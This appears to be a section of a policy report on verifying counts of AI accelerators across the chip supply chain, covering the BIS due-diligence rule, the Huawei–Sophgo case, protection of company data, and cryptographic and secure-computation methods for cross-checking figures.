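Having several suppliers of the same part makes this kind of cheating easier. A plant that buys from three memory makers needs only one of them to under-report, and if each has a 5% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. Requiring the foundry to report too makes cheating harder, because the plant then has to hide dies as well as memory. If the foundry also has a 5% chance of agreeing, the chance that the plant gets help from both stages is about 0.7%. These figures assume that the suppliers decide independently, so they don't hold if one owner, customer or government can persuade them all.

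### How separate reports can share a source

TSMC is the most important case of common ownership, since it both makes and packages dies. If its die and package counts agree, an authority worried about TSMC's management should treat them as one piece of evidence. The counts are more independent if the suspect is an employee who can alter one plant's records but not the other's. Samsung makes logic dies and HBM and also packages chips, so if it did all three for an accelerator, it would supply all three counts.

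Firms with different owners can still report the same wrong number if they copy it from the same source. For example, a chip designer that takes its die count from TSMC's invoices has not made an independent count. The authority should therefore ask how each firm arrived at its figure and prefer figures recorded by the firm's own machines.

A supplier may also accept a false figure to keep a customer. Nvidia took about 69% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, so a memory maker would risk a lot of business by contradicting it. Memory makers probably depend less on TSMC, so their counts are a better check on TSMC's figures than on Nvidia's. A supplier with few customers may be more willing to go along with a false figure. Patel and colleagues argue that Samsung had a commercial motive to sell HBM to China because it had little place in Western AI supply chains.

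Shared state control is the hardest connection to deal with, because a government can give orders to companies that have no business with one another. The United States keeps lists of chip designers and packaging firms that it trusts to describe chips accurately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) excludes from these lists companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, on the grounds that they risk "facing significant pressure to provide inaccurate information".

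China could say the same about American influence. US export rules apply to advanced chips made abroad with US technology, so the US government has leverage over TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix as well as the American memory maker Micron. China might not accept matching reports from these companies as independent. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for this by supporting separate verification efforts by the United States and China. For a chip account, that could mean letting both countries send inspectors to the same factories.

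### What each group of participants can reveal

The table compares four groups of reporting companies. It assumes that the companies are independent and that inspectors don't count anything themselves.

| Who reports | Undeclared production | Diversion of loose dies or memory | Diversion of finished accelerators or servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry only | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Foundry and memory makers | Possible sign: more memory than the declared dies need | Possible sign: one part sells faster than the other | Missed |
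| Foundry, memory makers and packaging plants | Revealed if a declared supplier provided the missing parts and reported them honestly | Revealed by a shortage at the plant or a mismatch between shipments and receipts | Revealed only if the accelerators disappear before leaving the plant |
| All stages to the server | As above, and also if a declared assembler reports unregistered accelerators | As above | Revealed up to the assembler's shipments, missed after the sale |

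A foundry's report can't be checked on its own, because nobody else has counted the same dies. Memory makers' reports provide a second count to compare it with, but they leave a lot of doubt. If memory makers report more stacks than the declared dies need, the authority can't tell whether the extra stacks went into undeclared accelerators or into storage without figures from packaging plants.

Reports from packaging plants are the most useful for cross-checking because these plants receive both the dies and the memory and count the finished chips. When TSMC does the packaging, its report adds little evidence about the dies, since TSMC also makes them, but its memory count can still be checked against reports from separate companies.

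A single company that doesn't report can weaken the check on a whole stage. Suppose a memory maker that supplies a fifth of the 824,744 stacks in the running example refuses to report. To hide 3,000 accelerators, the packaging plant would have to conceal 24,744 stacks, which it could do by understating that supplier's deliveries by 15%. If TSMC runs the plant, it could also adjust the die figures, and inspectors would have no outside record to compare them with. Inspectors would have to count that supplier's stacks as they arrived at the plant.

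### TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators

Accurate counts don't help if the customer lies about what the chips are for. In 2024, TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. The die reportedly matched a chip that TSMC had made for Xiamen Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm* relays a Reuters report that TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reports that Sophgo was not on the US restricted list at the time, so checking the customer's name against that list would not have flagged it.

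Estimates of how many dies reached Huawei range from 2 million to about 3 million. Government officials told the think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* describes this as "as many as two million", which turns a minimum into a maximum. Patel and colleagues estimate more than 2.9 million. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* attributes an estimate of about 3 million to them and to another analyst, Lennart Heim.

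Patel also estimated that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through Sophgo, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. This is compatible with the figure of 2.9 million dies. The die measures 665 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a wafer. If 70% of them worked, 2.9 million good dies would take about 52,000 wafers, and $500 million would be roughly $9,700 per wafer. That price is plausible for TSMC's 7 nm process, given that Epoch AI assumes $17,500 for the newer 5 nm process. But both figures come from Patel, so their agreement doesn't rule out the lower estimate.

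The difference between 2 million and 3 million dies is enough for 500,000 two-die accelerators before packaging losses, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China through 2025. TSMC's shipping records should show the actual number of dies.

They would not have exposed the scheme, because the quantities could be accurate even if the customer's description of the product and its user was false. If memory makers had been required to name the product each HBM stack was for, comparing dies with stacks might have raised questions, since Sophgo would have had no stacks to match its dies. Sophgo could still have claimed that its product didn't use HBM, and only an independent packaging plant could have contradicted that.

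### The US foundry due-diligence rule

The United States brought packaging plants into its checks in January 2025. Before then, its guidance was for foundries to investigate orders for chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS found that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were fast enough to need a licence, and that a customer could order small dies and have another company combine them into a powerful package. For example, at 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a 250-square-millimetre die has 25 billion transistors, and a package of four has 100 billion.

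Under the new rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip exported by a foundry or packaging firm is a controlled AI chip if it was made on a 16/14 nm or more advanced process. There are three ways to overcome the presumption.

| Route | Who vouches for the chip | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted designer | A designer that BIS has approved or that qualifies as "authorized" | Open |
| Packaging by the foundry | The foundry, if it packages the chip outside China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | Closed for designers linked to certain countries |
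| Packaging by an approved firm | One of 24 packaging firms on a BIS list | Closed for the same designers |

For the two packaging routes, the company has to attest that the whole package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Under the rule, the company estimates the number of transistors by multiplying each die's area by the transistor density of the manufacturing process, so it doesn't have to count them or trust the customer. A packaging firm can measure the area itself but has to learn from the foundry which process was used, so its attestation is not fully independent.

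This method would probably have caught the Sophgo order. A 665-square-millimetre die has more than 30 billion transistors if its density is above about 45 million per square millimetre, which TSMC's 7 nm process easily exceeds. Sophgo is based in China, so it couldn't have used the trusted-designer route either. A front company in Taiwan or an allied country might have had more success if it hid its real owner, although TSMC would have had to vet it and report its orders.

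The rule protects against a dishonest designer but not a dishonest foundry. The foundries TSMC, Samsung and Intel are also on the list of approved packaging firms. BIS considers a foundry's report reliable when the foundry also does the packaging, because it will know what is in the final product. That is reasonable if a customer might be deceiving the foundry, but a foundry that is hiding chips would control both the fabrication and packaging records. The rule also has no list of approved foundries, though it has lists of approved designers and packaging firms.

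Attestations describe a package's contents but don't include how many packages the plant made. The only counts come from foundries' quarterly reports, which cover authorized designers but not approved ones. The original approved list has 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet. BIS therefore receives no counts under this requirement for most of the world's AI accelerators. Extending the reports to approved designers would be a simple first step towards a full account.

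The rule is still in force, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed it twice. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) made the first change, postponing the 180-day limit on authorized status from April 13 (the date in ArentFox Schiff's summary) to December 31, 2026. BIS expected the extension to produce 20 more approved designers, whose chips would then no longer appear in the quarterly reports.

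In November 2026, BIS closed the two packaging routes to designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Russia and other countries of concern, as well as Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil (이, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 2026). The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting a design into dies that stay below the transistor limit. BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

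BIS has also started to use outside laboratories. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers licences for certain chip exports to China case by case. One condition is that an independent third party in the United States tests the chip's performance. A laboratory has no chips of its own to hide, so it could be a good independent source, provided that the seller doesn't choose and pay it without oversight. If every unit passed through the laboratory, it could also count them.

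### A supply chain within one country

None of these checks works if a country makes accelerators entirely from its own parts and reports nothing. China is the country most likely to do this. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that China's largest foundry, SMIC, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They also reported that Huawei was building its own factories.

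A small share of that capacity would be enough for a large programme. Suppose SMIC used 5% of its advanced wafers in 2026 for dies the size of Huawei's, with 80 dies per wafer and 40% of them working. It would make about 1.15 million working dies, enough for 576,000 two-die accelerators before packaging losses. The 40% is only an illustration, but it is consistent with the analysts' view that SMIC could make more than a million dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity.

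Those accelerators would need 4.6 million HBM stacks. After supplying the TSMC dies, the Chinese stockpile would have only about 1.4 million left, enough for 175,000 more accelerators. Patel and colleagues consider memory the main bottleneck, while 3DTested's article describes foundry capacity as a bottleneck too. In 2025 Patel judged that Chinese memory makers such as ChangXin were still far from mass-producing HBM. Chinese packaging is probably also less efficient, since his team assumes lower yields than at foreign firms such as ASE and Amkor.

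Foreign memory makers' records give outsiders a partial check for now. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million HBM stacks that entered China. Those 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's two-die accelerators, so any output beyond that would need memory from another source. This limit will become less useful as Chinese companies make more HBM. Once every part is made in China, a foreign authority could still estimate output from equipment purchases, satellite images or teardowns, but it would have no receipts or shipments to reconcile.

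If China agreed to report, matching figures from its foundry, memory and packaging companies would be weak evidence that the counts were accurate, because a government that wanted to hide 50,000 accelerators could tell each company what to write. The same problem could arise in other countries, including the United States, where Intel can make dies, Micron can make memory, and Intel and Amkor can package them. Scher and Thiergart design their verification methods for cheating by well-resourced governments. Meeting that standard in a domestic supply chain would require foreign inspectors to count wafers, dies and memory stacks themselves, using company reports to decide where to look and what number to expect.

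### A few participants or full coverage

A small group of reporting companies would be much easier to set up, and it would produce fewer false alarms because every additional site adds more. TSMC and the three main HBM makers are based in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so an account could start with the cooperation of three governments. BIS used similar reasoning when it put its reporting duty on foundries, because only a few can make these chips and they can help verify a much larger number of designers and packaging firms. AI accelerators use most of the world's HBM, so memory makers' figures are informative even before anyone separates out other products.

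But reports from only a small group of chip and memory makers would not reveal diversion after assembly, as alleged in the Super Micro case. Requiring every stage to report would address this, though it would add hundreds of resellers and buyers, some of whom have a reason to lie.

The best stages to start with depend on which violation the authority worries about most. An export-control agency should probably begin with assemblers and large buyers, and a treaty body with foundries, memory makers and packaging plants.

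Either could expand its coverage by making participation a condition of supply. Foundries and memory makers would ship AI parts only to packaging plants that report, and those plants would ship only to assemblers that report. A packaging plant that refused to report would lose its supplies, so the authority wouldn't need every government's agreement in advance. The rule would be harder to extend to resellers, because a front company can sign up and file false reports. It would also put no pressure on companies in a fully domestic chain, since they don't need parts from participating suppliers.

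## Obtaining figures that companies keep secret

A company that has diverted no chips may still refuse to report, because several figures in a chip account are trade secrets. *CHIPS Act money may not be worth the trouble*, a 2023 news article, calls yield a key indicator of a chipmaker's capabilities. Yield also reveals costs. If a wafer costs $17,500 and has room for 60 dies, each good die costs about $449 at a 65% yield and $417 at 70%. A competitor with these numbers would know how far the company could cut its prices in a price war.

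A list of wafer starts by customer would reveal the customers' product plans months in advance, because an accelerator's dies may enter fabrication half a year before anyone buys it. Memory makers worry more about prices, since a buyer who knows that a supplier has a full warehouse can ask for a discount. *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021) cites a source who thought that leaks about inventory and prices would hurt memory makers more than foundries, because one memory design goes into many devices.

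Contracts often oblige suppliers to keep customers' orders secret, and competition law restricts what rivals can tell one another about prices, volumes and customers. Even a published total can reveal a competitor's sales. Suppose two competing memory makers, A and B, ship 500,000 and 324,744 HBM stacks to the packaging plant in the running example. If the authority publishes the total of 824,744, A can subtract its own shipments to learn how many B sold.

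Companies also fear that one government will use their figures against another. An analyst told Lee and Yang that giving the United States information about Chinese customers would carry geopolitical risks. Chinese companies would have the same worry about American inspectors.

### What chipmakers withheld in 2021

The US Commerce Department ran into most of these objections during the chip shortage of 2021. In September it asked companies throughout the supply chain to answer a questionnaire by November 8. The questions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) covered sales, production times and stocks, but not yields. For the products with the largest backlogs, the department also asked companies to name their top three customers and give each one's share of sales.

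Answers were voluntary and could be confidential, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo threatened to compel them under the Defense Production Act. She told Bloomberg she wanted to know "where are the chips going, is there hoarding or stockpiling happening". A chip account would provide much the same information.

In October, TSMC announced that it would not hand over "confidential client information", according to Caixin's *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information* (2021). Other companies took a similar position.

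| Company | How it answered |
|---|---|
| TSMC | Gave no customer-specific information |
| Samsung | Gave no information on customers, citing its contracts, and asked Commerce to keep all its answers private |
| SK Hynix | Left out customer details and made only some answers public |
| ASE, a packaging firm | Left most of the public form blank and attached a confidential data sheet |
| Tower Semiconductor, a foundry | Named its customers' industries but not the customers |

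The US Commerce Department reportedly compromised by letting companies group their sales into categories such as cars, PCs and mobile devices, according to Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021). ETNews' *Consider the scope of submissions from overseas companies such as TSMC* reported that about 40 companies had made public submissions, most without customer information.

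The department was still satisfied with much of what it received. Its *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* reported more than 150 responses and gave only combined figures. For example, buyers' median stock of the hardest-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five. The department also followed up with companies that had answered less fully.

Broad categories are enough for studying a shortage, but they would be almost useless for a cross-check. If a memory maker reports only its total sales for servers, an authority can't compare them with one packaging plant's receipts. The customer's name connects the two records, and it was the detail the companies were most determined to withhold.

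### From voluntary answers to conditions

Commerce had more leverage when it offered money. In 2023 it asked applicants for subsidies under the CHIPS Act, a law to expand US chip production, for much more sensitive figures. These included wafer numbers, production volumes, yields and expected prices, according to KED Global's *Samsung, SK Hynix asked to swallow tough pill over US CHIPS Act*. Korean companies objected and may have negotiated over the details, but the request did not stop TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix from applying, and all three eventually received awards.

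The quarterly foundry reports to BIS list sales to each authorized designer, the kind of customer information TSMC withheld in 2021. The main difference from 2021 is that a foundry now has to report to use an easier export route. An authority would probably get better figures from memory makers by attaching a similar condition to their exports than by sending another voluntary questionnaire.

### How inspectorates protect company data

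Companies will still want to know what happens to their figures after they hand them over. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for its agreements with most countries, requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". A country can also ask inspectors to read especially sensitive design documents on its own premises instead of taking copies. In the United States, a company can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission not to send such a document to the IAEA. The commission then weighs the company's competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate.

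The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants, has similar rules. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors remove as little data as they can, and staff see only what they need for their work. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the director-general to investigate suspected breaches and discipline staff who broke the rules. The convention also exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company couldn't claim damages from the OPCW. A separate OPCW commission settles disputes about confidentiality.

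The best-known OPCW leak concerned the inquiry into a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, not company data. Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW’s Director-General Shares Report Findings with States Parties* reports that independent investigators found two former officials had disclosed highly protected information about the inquiry. The rules helped establish who was responsible, but couldn't make the information secret again.

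There seems to be no well-known case of either inspectorate leaking a company's production secrets. That is encouraging, though a company might not discover a leak or might not disclose it. The temptation to leak could also be greater with chips, because an inspector who saw the order books of all three main HBM makers would have information that every large buyer of memory would want.

### Using a trusted auditor

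An authority could avoid collecting the figures itself by appointing an independent auditor to compare them. Suppose the packaging plant wants to hide 3,000 accelerators, so it reports receiving only 800,000 of the 824,744 stacks that A and B shipped. The authority wants to know if shipments and reported receipts differ by more than 5,000 stacks. The auditor reads all three companies' records, calculates a gap of 24,744 and tells the authority only that the gap exceeds 5,000.

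Using an auditor is the simplest method, and an auditor can do things that software can't. For example, if supplier A counts samples as shipments but the plant doesn't count them as receipts, the auditor can read the invoices and correct the mistake before anyone raises an alarm.

But everyone has to trust the same auditor. China might reject an American accounting firm, and A might object to an auditor that also works for B. *The UN Guide on Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Official Statistics* (2023) notes that setting up a trusted third party can be slow, especially across borders.

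A central store of secrets is also an attractive target for theft. In 2013 Estonia's parliament passed a law that would have made companies send the tax office details of their sales and purchases, which officials would match to find fraud. Traders feared that an official could copy this "super database" and use it in a later private-sector job. The president blocked the law, partly because the database would contain almost all of the country's business secrets.

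### Committing to figures without revealing them

Companies can also keep their records private and give the authority only a hash of each one. A hash is a short code calculated from a record, like the one that Cankaya wants TSMC to publish for its list of dies. Nobody can feasibly work out the record from its hash, or find a different record with the same hash. If the authority later challenges a record, the company reveals it, and the authority recalculates the hash to check that the record hasn't changed.

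Hashing alone does not keep a number secret, because B could hash every whole number up to a million within seconds and see which one matches A's hash. *Verifiable Safeguards Records (VSR) for Nuclear Material Accountancy* (Reilly, 2026) would therefore have companies add a long random number, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it, and reveal the salt only when they open the entry.

Companies can hash each delivery, then combine the hashes in pairs until one is left. If the plant received the stacks in 64 equal deliveries, it would send the authority only the final hash. To prove later that a particular delivery was in the original list, it would reveal that entry, its salt and six other hashes, while keeping the other 63 deliveries secret.

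How much the companies have to reveal depends on how the plant cheats. If it understated every delivery by 3%, comparing the plant's figure for a single delivery with the memory maker's would expose the lie. If it left out two whole deliveries, or about 25,800 stacks, the authority would have to check 44 of the memory makers' 64 entries for a 90% chance of finding one that the plant had omitted, which would reveal more than two-thirds of the trade.

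Arms-control researchers have developed this idea furthest. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that a country commit to a full list of its nuclear sites and weapons at the start, then reveal it site by site as talks progress. In an appendix to *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (edited by Göttsche and Glaser), Philippe adds that a country accused of hiding a site could prove the site was already on its list without revealing what was there. A chip company could do the same for a warehouse. It could also add dummy entries to hide how many warehouses it has or deliveries it makes.

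*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system in which the United States and Russia would exchange a hash whenever a warhead moved or underwent maintenance. Each hash would come with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets the other side verify that the hidden record follows the treaty's rules without seeing the record. The system combines an American hash function with a Russian one, because neither country trusts the other's. Perry and Zhukov's team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

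A packaging plant could use the same kind of proof to show that its materials balance comes to zero without revealing any figures. But the dishonest plant in the example would pass, because its false figures balance. Exposing it would still require comparing its figures with the memory makers' shipments.

Reilly's draft includes that comparison for nuclear material. The sender and receiver each file a hash, and a body authorized to see both records compares them and files the result. Nobody could later correct a mismatch without leaving a trace. The timing of filings could still reveal when a plant was busy, so Reilly suggests filing on a fixed schedule, with blank records when there is nothing to report. The draft is one consultant's proposal and has not been adopted as a standard.

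Hashing takes little computation, and it would be worth doing even if an auditor or a government agency saw all the records, because it prevents a company from changing its record of last quarter's deliveries once it learns what its supplier reported.

### Comparing totals that nobody sees

With secure computation, companies can compare their figures without showing them to an auditor. Each company splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to the original, and sends one part to each of three servers run by different organisations. The table shows the calculation for the two memory makers and the plant.

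| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum, which no server sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's shipments | 812,004 | −650,310 | 338,306 | 500,000 |
| B's shipments | −95,120 | 410,733 | 9,131 | 324,744 |
| Plant's receipts | 221,450 | 77,925 | 500,625 | 800,000 |
| Shipments minus receipts | 495,434 | −317,502 | −153,188 | 24,744 |

Each server adds and subtracts only the numbers in its own column. If the servers published their results, anyone could add them up and find the gap of 24,744, but not the three companies' totals. To hide the size of the gap as well, the servers can compare it with 5,000 while it is still split into parts, and reveal only that it is larger. Real systems choose the parts so that each one looks completely random.

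The figures stay secret only if the servers' owners don't pool their columns. The number of times the authority can run the comparison must also be limited, because it could find the exact gap in about 20 runs with different thresholds.

Estonia came close to using this method. *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System* describes a prototype that Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues built after the president blocked the tax law. It compared what each company declared selling to a partner with what the partner declared buying. They proposed running it on servers at the tax office, the traders' association and a government registry centre. The tax office would see only risk scores and then request detailed records from suspicious companies. The other two hosts could stop the tax office from using repeated queries to extract more information.

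The team estimated that the prototype could process a month of Estonian data, about 50 million transactions, in ten days on €20,000 of hardware. The tax office normally processed returns in three days. Speed would matter much less for chips, because the running example has only about 1.1 million items even when every die, stack and package is counted individually.

Tax officials' more basic objection was that they would have to agree on their fraud tests with the other hosts, and they preferred to keep the tests secret. A chip authority would face the same problem, because a company that knows the alarm threshold can try to stay below it. The president later accepted a revised law that gave companies more time to adapt, and the tax office went ahead with an unencrypted system.

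According to the United Nations guide, statistical offices in the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands and Italy have tested similar methods for reconciling their import and export records. One test used secure computation, and the other used an enclave, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. Both tests started with figures that were already public, so they showed that the software worked but not that governments would trust it with secrets. Enclaves would be awkward for chip counts because the counts would cover companies such as AMD and Intel, which make the processors that contain enclaves.

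The guide also describes a test by Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, of a method that could help with item accounting. Two computers took between 2 and 30 minutes to compare lists of up to 20 million invented identifiers and find what share they had in common, without revealing the lists. If the memory makers and the packaging plant compared serial numbers this way, they would find that only 97% of the shipped stacks appeared in the plant's records.

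### False figures, and disclosure after an alarm

All of these methods depend on companies reporting true figures. If B agrees to help the plant and reports 300,000 stacks instead of 324,744, the auditor finds matching records, the hashes are valid and the servers calculate a gap of zero. Perry and Zhukov rely on national warhead databases, which they argue governments have strong reasons to keep accurate because a mistake could mean losing track of a weapon. A factory also has good reasons to keep accurate records, but it could keep a second, false set for the authority.

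Figures that companies report for other purposes can help a little in checking the hidden ones. In the Estonian prototype, the tax office could check that a company's hidden transactions added up to the totals in its ordinary tax return. A chip authority could compare a memory maker's hidden shipments with the revenue in its audited accounts, though prices vary too much for this to expose a small lie. Inspectors would still have to count some deliveries themselves, preferably before the companies file their hashes.

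After an alarm, someone has to decide which secret records to open. In the warhead system, a country that can't prove it followed the rules has to explain why, and the other country can refer the case to a joint commission. For the packaging plant, the servers could first repeat the comparison for each supplier. A's shipments would match the plant's receipts from A, while B's shipments would exceed the plant's receipts from B by 24,744. Only B and the plant would then need to open their delivery records, and A's figures would stay secret.

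The companies and the authority should agree on these steps before the first report, including who sees the records and how soon. If either side could decide alone, the plant would have strong reason to refuse access, and the authority could set the threshold at zero and use trivial gaps as an excuse to read all the records.

False alarms also reduce secrecy. With one test a quarter and a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest plant would have to open some of its records about once every five years. If the plant and its suppliers can't find the error in their own files, investigators will need to see invoices, stock lists and the storeroom, even if the software kept the original totals secret.
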